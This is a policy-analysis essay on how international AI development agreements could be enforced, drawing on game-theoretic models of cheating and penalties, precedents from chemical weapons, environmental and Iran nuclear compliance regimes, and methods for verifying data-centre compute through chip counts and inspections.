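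We can add a penalty F to the earlier payoffs for a single period. A cheater incurs it with probability c and an honest member with probability h. Complying is then worth 3 − hF, cheating 5 − cF, and staying outside 1. The penalty deters cheating if (c − h)F is at least 2, but states will join only if hF is at most 2.

If cheaters are penalized half the time and honest members 5% of the time, any penalty between 4.4 and 40 deters cheating without keeping honest states out. If honest members are penalized 20% of the time, the range shrinks to between 6.7 and 10. Above 25%, no penalty works, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating also keeps honest states out.

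More accurate findings of violations make both smaller and larger penalties workable, so drafters who cannot agree on a stiff penalty may do better to improve the evidence used to trigger penalties. The most law-abiding governments also have good reason to resist automatic penalties if they don't trust whoever makes the findings, because they could be wrongly punished.

### Waiting for someone else to punish

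When one of two states breaks the agreement, the other can punish it by resuming the race, which also protects the punisher. Other penalties, such as trade sanctions, hurt the states that impose them, while every member benefits if the rules survive, so each would rather another member act.

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, model this problem for NATO and the American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland. Each ally compares the value of upholding the rule against coercion with its share of the burden and the advantage of staying quiet. As more allies act, each one's share shrinks and staying out becomes more embarrassing. It therefore makes sense for an ally to join only once a critical number of others have acted.

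A simplified example shows how much the number of other states needed to persuade one to join can vary. Suppose upholding the rule is worth 3 to each state that helps punish a violator, the total cost of 9 is divided equally among those states, and staying silent is worth 1. A state will join if at least four others do. If the violator is a power whose retaliation doubles the total cost to 18 and whose friendship makes staying silent worth 2, a state will join only if at least eighteen others do.

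Adl and Williams observe that the NATO member most likely to break the rule is also the one the others most depend on to enforce rules. Allies near Russia fear losing American protection, and larger ones fear the economic consequences. An AI agreement would have much the same problem. Countries that rely on the United States for defence, or on China to buy their exports, would probably hope that others would punish a violation first.

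The model may even understate the difficulty, because it assumes that only the states that help uphold the rule benefit, when in reality those that stayed silent would benefit too. A state that commits visibly and early can make it easier for others to follow, and Adl and Williams interpret Denmark's 42 billion kroner of new Arctic defence spending partly in this way. A treaty could also make joining in easier by fixing in advance what each party will contribute to a penalty, so that no government has to wonder whether it will be acting alone.

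### Why a pause gets harder to keep

During a pause in AI development, the time available for a response can also shrink, even while everyone complies. Gan (2026) illustrates this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need twelve months to catch up rather than six.

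If both countries pause, they stop research that would make their models more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between their models stays the same. Both also keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns. The later in the pause a follower starts to cheat, the more chips it has to close the gap. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two. Comparing only the two countries' best models would not reveal that the follower could catch up faster.

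Gan then asks when the two governments would agree to a pause and keep it. Each values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and gets half of that control in a race or a joint pause. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. The four possible outcomes are then worth:

- joint pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
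- secret advance that the other side does not answer: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the other side advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A government that discovers cheating will restart its own programme because racing is better than waiting, so its threat to restart is credible.

To deter cheating, the chance of discovering it within the response window must be at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. This is the simple condition above with the chance of detection in place of patience. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach 32%. But for each country, the pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the cost that Gan assumes, they can afford enough monitoring only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The follower's catch-up time falls below that length after 18.9 months.

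| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never |

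Matched safety research makes the pause safer without slowing the follower down. A safer pause is worth more to both sides, so they will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The figure for cheaper monitoring marks the end of the period the model covers, because after month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, a cheater could no longer catch up before the pause ended.

The last row is the most worrying for the United States and China if they are closer than in Gan's main example. A follower with equal computing power would catch up in 4.4 months from the start. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible again, at least at first.

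Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, so these months are not forecasts. They also change a lot under other reasonable assumptions. When Gan replaces the chances of catastrophe in the game with those from the paper's own simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so its threat to respond is not credible. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation lasts until month 0.1.

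Some other simplifications probably make cooperation look easier than it is. The monitors never raise a false alarm, and monitoring costs only money, although real inspections can also expose military secrets. Gan gives the follower a fixed twelve months to answer a breach by the leader, and letting that period shrink as well can bring the main result down to month 12.4. On the other hand, Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, the leader would still be the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it ignored the breach until the pause ended.

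Deterrence is also a lower standard than safety. Monitoring that is just enough to deter a calculating government would still miss 68% of secret advances until it was too late, so a leader who misjudged the odds and tried anyway would probably succeed. Cutting that chance to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring from the first day, which is more than three times as much as either country would pay for.

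If chips accumulate during a pause, detection that is fast enough at the start will later be too slow. This conclusion is more reliable than the specific dates. In Gan's example, discovering a breach after ten months is soon enough at the beginning of the pause but too late a year into it. A long pause, such as the five years that the AI Futures Project proposes in its Plan A, would need a detection standard that tightens over time or a limit on new chips.

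### Whether fear of the technology is enough

The governments in Gan's game would want to cheat if they could get away with it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments would not want to cheat if they understood artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at almost everything.

The case for racing assumes that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a rival about to lose the race has reason to attack before it ends. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control, and progress fast enough to produce such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even under control, the system would give a few people enough power to end democracy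 at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an informed government would rather see both sides hold back than race alone.

Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the paper's table reverses these last two numbers, but then holding back would always be best, which contradicts the text.) Each side has a reason to race only if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a government does better on average by holding back if it sees a chance of just over 11% that its rival will do the same. Inspections could therefore be enough even if they were far from perfect, and Katzke and Futerman suggest that "the specter of such conflict may be enforcement enough".

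The 11% depends heavily on what happens to a state that holds back alone. Suppose racing alone is worth 9 and being left behind is worth −50. This is still a trust dilemma because both sides prefer mutual restraint, but a government now has to be 98% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The assumptions in *The Manhattan Trap* point towards this second case, because a state without ASI would be at the mercy of one that had it. Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. If the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of ASI, but a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States does not, and regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build ASI.

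Much of the disagreement with Gan is about how likely a lone secret advance is to end in catastrophe. Gan assumes a 20% chance. If governments put it above 34%, cheating is worth less than a joint pause under Gan's formula, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. Nobody knows the true figure, and leaders may not come close to agreeing on one. President Trump's comments on the race suggest that he sees its potential rewards more clearly than its dangers.

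A government that sees the danger also has to convince its rival that it does, and a change of leader could undo the effect. For these reasons, *The Manhattan Trap* doesn't show that an agreement could work without enforcement. It better supports working on shared assessments of the risk. In the simple condition at the start of this section, convincing a government that undetected cheating is worth 4 instead of 5 would extend the time allowed for detection from six periods to ten.

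### Penalties or assistance

A different argument against penalties, made by the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes in the early 1990s, is that states seldom break treaties on purpose. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which disputes their view, describes it as follows. States usually comply, and most breaches come from ambiguous wording, from governments that lack the means to comply, or from social and economic changes that governments cannot control. The remedies are then better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness.

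Chayes and Chayes also distrusted sanctions. They argued that only major powers can impose sanctions alone, that sanctions work best against weak countries, and that retaliation for a minor breach can set off a long series of reprisals. Some of the European Union's cases, such as those over missing sewage works, fit this account.

Downs and colleagues accept that governments generally comply with treaties but deny that this shows penalties are unnecessary. They compare treaties to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after the school board cuts rehearsals. The players may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Similarly, governments that cannot enforce a demanding treaty may sign an easy one and comply with it.

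Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and have a discount factor of 0.95. Two periods of punishment for each breach are enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even permanent punishment could sustain a cut of only about 37%.

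Many well-kept treaties look shallow by this measure. In their first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at the numbers they already had or were building. Their second would have allowed them to increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before the Montreal Protocol was ratified. In world trade, by contrast, members accepted stronger enforcement when they took on deeper commitments under the WTO. The previous trade system had authorised retaliation only once.

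Other breaches were plainly deliberate. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* were each about 20% larger than their governments had announced. Both countries were able to weigh their ships, so the discrepancies were not measurement errors.

Some deep treaties had no formal penalties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, and the first START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system soon ceased to exist, so nobody can say what it would have done without formal penalties. This argument is more persuasive for START than for the 1987 treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it collapsed. But the 1987 treaty had an informal penalty, since either side could withdraw and build the missiles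 again. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of a breach.

A serious limit on AI training would be a deep commitment, because the leading companies and their governments want to build larger models. Downs and colleagues' argument therefore applies to it more than Chayes and Chayes's does. Washington and Beijing both have the means to find a large data centre on their own territory. Help with inspections is more useful to other countries that host data centres but have few people able to inspect them, and clear definitions would prevent some honest disputes everywhere. A hotline for AI accidents requires so little of either side that it may need no penalties at all.

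The two camps also disagree about how openness deters cheating. Chayes and Chayes thought that a high chance of discovery would deter it even without sanctions, because the cheater could expect to gain less. Downs and colleagues answered that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes. American officials knew about or suspected some of Japan's naval breaches, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. For AI, discovery alone could help if it let other states protect themselves in time, but if they did nothing, the cheater would lose little.

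### What the statistics can show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), the largest attempt to measure whether treaties work, found little effect in most fields. It combined the results of earlier quantitative studies. Steven Hoffman writes on Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to pool, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work*.

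Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while treaties in the other five fields studied (the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security) mostly did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman compared four features of treaty design. Only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from treaty bodies, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. The researchers had planned to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism in their protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by trying many comparisons.

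This supports Downs and colleagues more than Chayes and Chayes, but Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties seemed to work by changing norms and expectations rather than through long legal processes. The transparency result is consistent with the view that openness achieves little when no response follows, so it does not mean that an AI treaty could do without inspections.

Treaties often leave out enforcement. In a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found that only about half had any provision for resolving disputes. These provisions were more common where the parties had strong incentives to cheat or were uncertain about each other's behaviour. Because governments don't include enforcement clauses at random, the effect of those clauses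 is hard to measure.

Suppose that penalties raise compliance with difficult treaties from 40% to 70%, and that states comply with easy treaties 90% of the time without penalties. If drafters put penalties only into the difficult treaties, a survey will find 70% compliance with penalties and 90% without. Penalties will appear to reduce compliance, although they raised it by 30 percentage points where they were used. The opposite error is just as possible. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, in which case penalties will appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway.

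The choice to join raises a similar problem. In the same review, the Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour. One explanation, reported in York University's *Do international treaties actually work* (2022), is that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences for ignoring them. Researchers can adjust for some differences between countries that join and those that do not, but they cannot easily measure what a government privately intended when it signed.

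No dataset of existing treaties includes the ones that governments abandoned because they saw no way to enforce them. If Downs and colleagues are right, many of the deepest agreements are missing for that reason, and a limit on AI training would be that kind of agreement. The review also covered only treaties among three or more countries, but the first serious agreement on AI may well be between two.

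These gaps matter when advocates apply the findings to AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) connects the success of trade treaties to a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues that states restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack an international certificate. The proposal may be good, but the statistics only weakly support it. Trade treaties do increase trade, which exporters in every member country want. It doesn't follow that a threat to trade would make a government give up a technology it considers vital to its security.

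## Inspections and findings without a central enforcer

Some treaties divide enforcement between a common body, which inspects sites or makes findings, and the member states, which decide how to respond. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works this way, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. On their own, these bodies can punish a member only by suspending its rights or withholding assistance. Their findings still matter because a government that bases sanctions on a neutral report is harder to accuse of inventing a pretext than one that relies on its own intelligence.

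### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and OPCW inspectors routinely visit the sites that its parties declare. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a party that suspects a violation can also request a *challenge inspection*, a short-notice inspection of any site under another party's control, declared or not. The other party must let the inspectors in.

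A worried government may first ask for an explanation, directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, and the other side then has ten days to answer. But it can also skip this and go straight to an inspection. The last three time limits below come from the convention's Verification Annex:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The OPCW's Director-General and Executive Council receive the request | Both at the same time |
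| The Council may stop the inspection | Within 12 hours |
| The Director-General notifies the accused state | At least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive |
| The inspectors enter the site | At most 108 hours after reaching the country |
| The inspection ends | After 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it |
| The inspectors deliver their final report | Within 30 days of the inspection |

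The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and three quarters of all its members (31 of 41 states) vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspection therefore goes ahead by default, much as a WTO report takes effect unless every member opposes it.

After the inspectors report, the Council reviews whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the costs. No action follows a breach by default. The Council needs a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, to act, so fourteen governments can stop it, while eleven are enough to keep an inspection going. The strongest measures are up to the Conference of all the parties, which can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures against it, or refer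 a grave case to the United Nations.

The rule for starting inspections would be easy to copy in an AI treaty, and inspections would be even harder to block if the treaty had few members. If ten states all sat on the council, stopping an inspection would take eight votes. The two states in dispute could not vote, so all eight others would have to agree. In a treaty between only the United States and China, no state would be able to vote to stop an inspection.

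The rules on access would need more changes. An inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Verification Annex allows it to cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, but in a data centre most of the evidence is on the computers that the state could log off.

The timetable is also too slow to interrupt a training run. Inspectors might wait four and a half days to get in, whereas 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. The chips and the electricity records would still be there, but the state could have moved the model and wiped the logs. A challenge inspection could support a finding that a state had cheated, but to stop a run, an AI treaty would need inspectors or monitoring equipment already at the large sites.

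### Why no state has used the right

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the almost thirty years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, even when it suspected another state of breaking the rules. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention in its first five years but never asked to inspect an Iranian site. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to confirm which poison the attackers had used, but did not ask to inspect a Russian laboratory.

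One explanation, given by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, is that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. The patron usually can't block the inspection, since that would take 31 votes. But it can punish the accuser and gather the 14 votes needed to keep the Council from acting. In an AI agreement, the suspect might itself be a great power.

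The request is also risky for the state that makes it. That state must hand over the information behind its suspicion, which could expose a spy or an intercepted phone line. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used those four and a half days to clean up, the accuser looks foolish and the accused appears innocent. The accused state can also make its own request in response.

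Less confrontational methods often work too. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the OPCW has successfully dealt with a range of shortcomings through informal clarifications, technical assistance and Council decisions that set specific targets. Many of these shortcomings were probably unintentional, so a challenge inspection would have been excessive.

In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. An inspection would have been legal, which the strikes probably were not. It is less clear that an inspection would have changed Syria's behaviour, given what happened when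 the OPCW did produce a finding.

In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities involved. Syria missed the October deadline, and the matter went to the Conference (Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020)). In April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation.

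The right to a challenge inspection may deter some breaches even though nobody uses it, but there is no good way to measure this. Each year without a request also makes the first one more dramatic. New START avoided this problem by giving the United States and Russia a quota of eighteen on-site inspections each per year. Those inspections took place at declared bases and implied no accusation, so both sides used them for years. An AI treaty could give each party a similar quota and let it use some of the visits to inspect undeclared sites without explanation.

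### Who opens cases when several can

The reluctance to accuse extends beyond chemical weapons. Several environmental treaties have committees that examine breaches, and most allow more than one actor to start a case, so researchers can compare which actors do.

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, any party with concerns about another may submit them in writing with supporting information (Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*). The treaty's secretariat may also refer a case, and a party may report itself. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited the greenhouse-gas emissions of developed countries, let states report others or themselves, and expert review teams could raise problems they found in a country's reports. Under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, parties and the secretariat can also bring cases to a committee.

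| Treaty | State against another state | Secretariat or expert reviewers | State reporting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, to 2009 | 0 | Most cases | Several countries, including Russia |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1, against 15 states | 12 | 0 by mid-2017 |
| Basel Convention, to 2009 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for Montreal and Basel come from *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009), which gives no exact totals for the Montreal cases. The committee's later practice looks similar. At its 74th meeting, it again worked from the secretariat's summary of data the parties had submitted, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

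The UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC) lists twelve cases before the enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee, two of them against Ukraine. Expert reviewers almost certainly started all twelve, though the list does not show this. They started Kazakhstan's, for example, according to Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Kazakhstan under the Kyoto Protocol*. By mid-2017 no state had reported itself, and the only complaint by a state had gone to the committee's facilitative branch, which gives advice (UNFCCC's *Experience of the facilitative branch of the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee* (2017)).

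South Africa made that complaint in May 2006 as chair of a group of developing countries. It alleged only that fifteen countries, including Canada, France, Germany and Russia, were late with their national reports. The branch dropped the matter for Latvia and Slovenia, which had since sent theirs. For the other thirteen, neither a proposal to proceed nor a proposal to drop the case won the necessary three quarters of the votes. Opponents objected that South Africa had acted for a group and had not properly named the accused. Treves and colleagues' book calls this objection too formalistic, since the secretariat already knew whose reports were missing. The branch therefore reached no decision on the thirteen countries, even though their breach was obvious and dozens of governments backed the complaint.

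Secretariats and reviewers open many more cases than governments do, partly because they have more information. Under the Montreal Protocol, each party sends its figures to the secretariat, which can see that a country has missed its target, while other governments usually can't. This explanation would apply less to AI, since the American and Chinese intelligence services will often know more about each other's data centres than any secretariat does. The other reason is diplomatic. The Basel committee itself suspected that parties saw a submission as a strong diplomatic act, and it would be a stronger one between rivals.

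States report themselves when they expect to gain from it. In 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine announced that they could not meet their Montreal Protocol deadlines and asked for five more years. The committee treated this as self-reporting. The parties then approved financial help for Russia along with limits on its trade in the gases, over Russia's objection. The protocol's fund for developing countries, which received $470 million for 2006 to 2008, gave poorer members a similar reason to admit to difficulties. Kyoto's enforcement branch could suspend a country from emissions trading, and no country reported itself to the branch. An AI treaty could reward self-reporting with a lighter penalty, which might work for a government that discovers a breach by one of its companies but would not work for one that ordered the breach.

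The power to open cases isn't enough either. The Basel Convention's secretariat could refer cases but had referred none by 2009. Members can also withhold data from a secretariat. EU governments gave their figures on trade in ozone-depleting chemicals only to the European Commission, on condition that it kept them confidential, so the Montreal Protocol's bodies could not assess individual EU countries. Even when a treaty body finds a violation, the finding may be hard to enforce. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* notes that these procedures produce no formally binding decisions, with Kyoto's enforcement branch as a possible exception. Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto target, withdrew from the protocol.

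Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, the compliance committee must take up a case whenever a country misses a mandatory submission, and no state can bring a case against another. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, reports that the committee found 208 failures in 2025. (It attributes them to 208 parties, but the agreement has fewer than 200, so the figure must count cases.) About 59 were still pending in August 2026. As with the European Commission's cases over missed deadlines, the automatic rule leads to many findings of breaches that anyone can see.

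An AI treaty that relied on state complaints alone would probably produce very few cases. The main evidence against this is the WTO's hundreds of disputes, but exporters with money at stake are behind most of them. The environmental treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention are a closer comparison, because enforcing a limit on AI training would benefit everyone but strain the accuser's diplomatic relations. States should keep the right to complain, because they may know things that nobody else does, but someone else should have it too. The simplest breaches, such as a missing declaration of chip stocks, should open a case automatically.

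### Iran and the snapback vote

The events of 2025 in Iran tested almost every part of this middle form: an inspectorate with decades of experience, a formal finding, and a voting rule under which no state could veto penalties.

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare that Iran had breached its separate duty to account for its nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel had prepared its attack for months, so the finding can hardly have caused it, but the attacks left no time for the finding to lead to anything else. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which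 lost track of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

The UN's own penalties came later. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, contained a procedure called *snapback*. A participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. UN News (2025) describes the effect as automatic. Permanent members can normally veto new sanctions, but under snapback they could veto only the resolution to keep the old ones lifted.

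France, Germany and Britain started the procedure on 28 August, less than two months before it was due to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, according to the Jewish Virtual Library, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow more time for diplomacy failed a week later. The sanctions returned on 28 September, along with UN bans on Iranian uranium enrichment and missile development (Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

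The rule worked as intended. Two permanent members, one of them a close partner of Iran, opposed the sanctions but could not block them, as they could have without the rule. The rule also set a deadline, which kept anyone from stalling the question in committee.

But it could not make anyone apply the sanctions. Russia argued that the three European countries had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and broken the deal themselves. The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025) quotes an analyst, Maya Ungar, who expected some countries to enforce the sanctions and others to reject them. She saw one possible advantage in this, which was that if Iran and its partners treated the sanctions as void, Iran might feel less need to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a step that could have provoked another Israeli attack.

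Snapback also did not restore the inspections. Iran had agreed with the IAEA in early September to resume cooperation, but it responded to the sanctions by moving to suspend that agreement. If a penalty leads a state to shut inspectors out, it can leave everyone knowing less than before. This would be a serious risk with AI, where a few unobserved months might matter more than any sanction. Snapback was also slow. Sanctions returned 108 days after the Board's finding, while the bombing began one day after it.

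There must be no dispute about who may trigger such a rule. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal, and 13 of the Council's 15 members held that it had lost the right. The drafters of an AI treaty could state whether a party keeps the right to trigger the rule if it has suspended its own obligations or if others accuse it of a breach.

In principle, a snapback rule would work even against the United States or China, because no veto could block the return of sanctions. But both countries would first have to vote for the rule, and there would have to be suspended sanctions to restore. In Iran's case, the Security Council had adopted sanctions between 2006 and 2010. There are no suspended UN sanctions against the United States or China, and it is hard to imagine either country agreeing to create them.

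### What inspectors could prove about AI

A common body could start collecting evidence about AI development fairly soon. Parties could declare their data centres, chip stocks and large training runs, and inspectors could visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. They prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread a training run over many buildings.

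A chip count has to be very accurate. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, so the missing 20,000 chips could complete one in just over two weeks. The discrepancy might come entirely from broken chips and bad paperwork, but the inspectors would have no way to tell.

Inspectors also can't tell what chips are doing just by counting them. One approach is *compute accounting*, in which a data centre records every job, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the site has to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden run. A site with 20,000 chips has 600,000 chip-days in a month. If inspectors verify 90% of them, the remaining 60,000 are far too few for a forbidden run. But five such sites would together leave 300,000, which is enough if the country can train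 one model across all five. A single site would accumulate enough in about five months. Inspectors would therefore have to add up unverified chip-days across the whole country and over time.

Verifying the computing jobs is the difficult part. Inspectors could repeat a sample of them on computers that both sides trust, or attach devices that record the traffic between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. States could probably get around all three until there has been much more research and testing. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. These are available now, but it is unclear how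 well they work. A whistleblower programme, for instance, depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are.

Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that training across many small sites will work well and that militaries will use AI for secret work. Scher and Thiergart agree that most methods need years of development, but stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Much of the difference is about what governments would tolerate, because an inspector who could read every log in a data centre would need few special devices but could also steal the model.

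With current methods, then, a body could reach quite firm findings on some questions and only guesses on others:

| Question | Likely evidence | Confidence today |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state omit a known site from its declaration? | Satellite images, power records, a visit | High |
| Did it refuse or delay an inspection? | The inspectors' own report | Very high |
| Are chips missing from a declared site? | Counts, sales records, cameras | Fairly high, with access |
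| Does it have a hidden data centre? | Intelligence, whistleblowers, missing chips | Low to moderate |
| Did a declared site exceed the compute threshold? | Logs, power use, staff interviews | Low, unless the state opens its records |

These ratings are rough judgments, but they suggest that the question governments care about most is among the hardest to answer. A treaty should therefore make undeclared sites, missing chips and refused inspections breaches in themselves, with real consequences. Otherwise a state could obstruct inspectors and then correctly say that no violation had been proved. Baker and colleagues mention this option for refusals, and note that states under nuclear inspection already face a presumption of guilt if they do not cooperate.

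A government that learns of a hidden site from a secret source could give inspectors the location without saying how it found out. This is the best use of a challenge inspection for AI, because it would protect the source and base the finding on what the inspectors saw.

### Who would inspect

At a two-day research workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

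Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs its own inspectorate, partly because the findings of neutral officials are harder to dismiss. The advice is sensible, but the data support it only loosely. They show which mechanisms governments chose but not whether those mechanisms worked, and the 99 mechanisms are not all independent examples because they come from only 33 treaties. Slightly over half of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties did not use institutional inspectors.

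For an agreement between only the United States and China, the same data instead favor having the two countries inspect each other directly. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. No neutral body was involved. All ten clauses in the dataset that forbid interference with satellites and similar means of surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, also come from two-party treaties. Washington and Beijing could adopt such clauses without creating any institution. But each would then have to rely on its own inspectors' findings alone, and would again be judging its rival's compliance.

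Staffing a neutral inspectorate would be expensive. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspectors would also have to revise their methods every year or two, whereas the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work.

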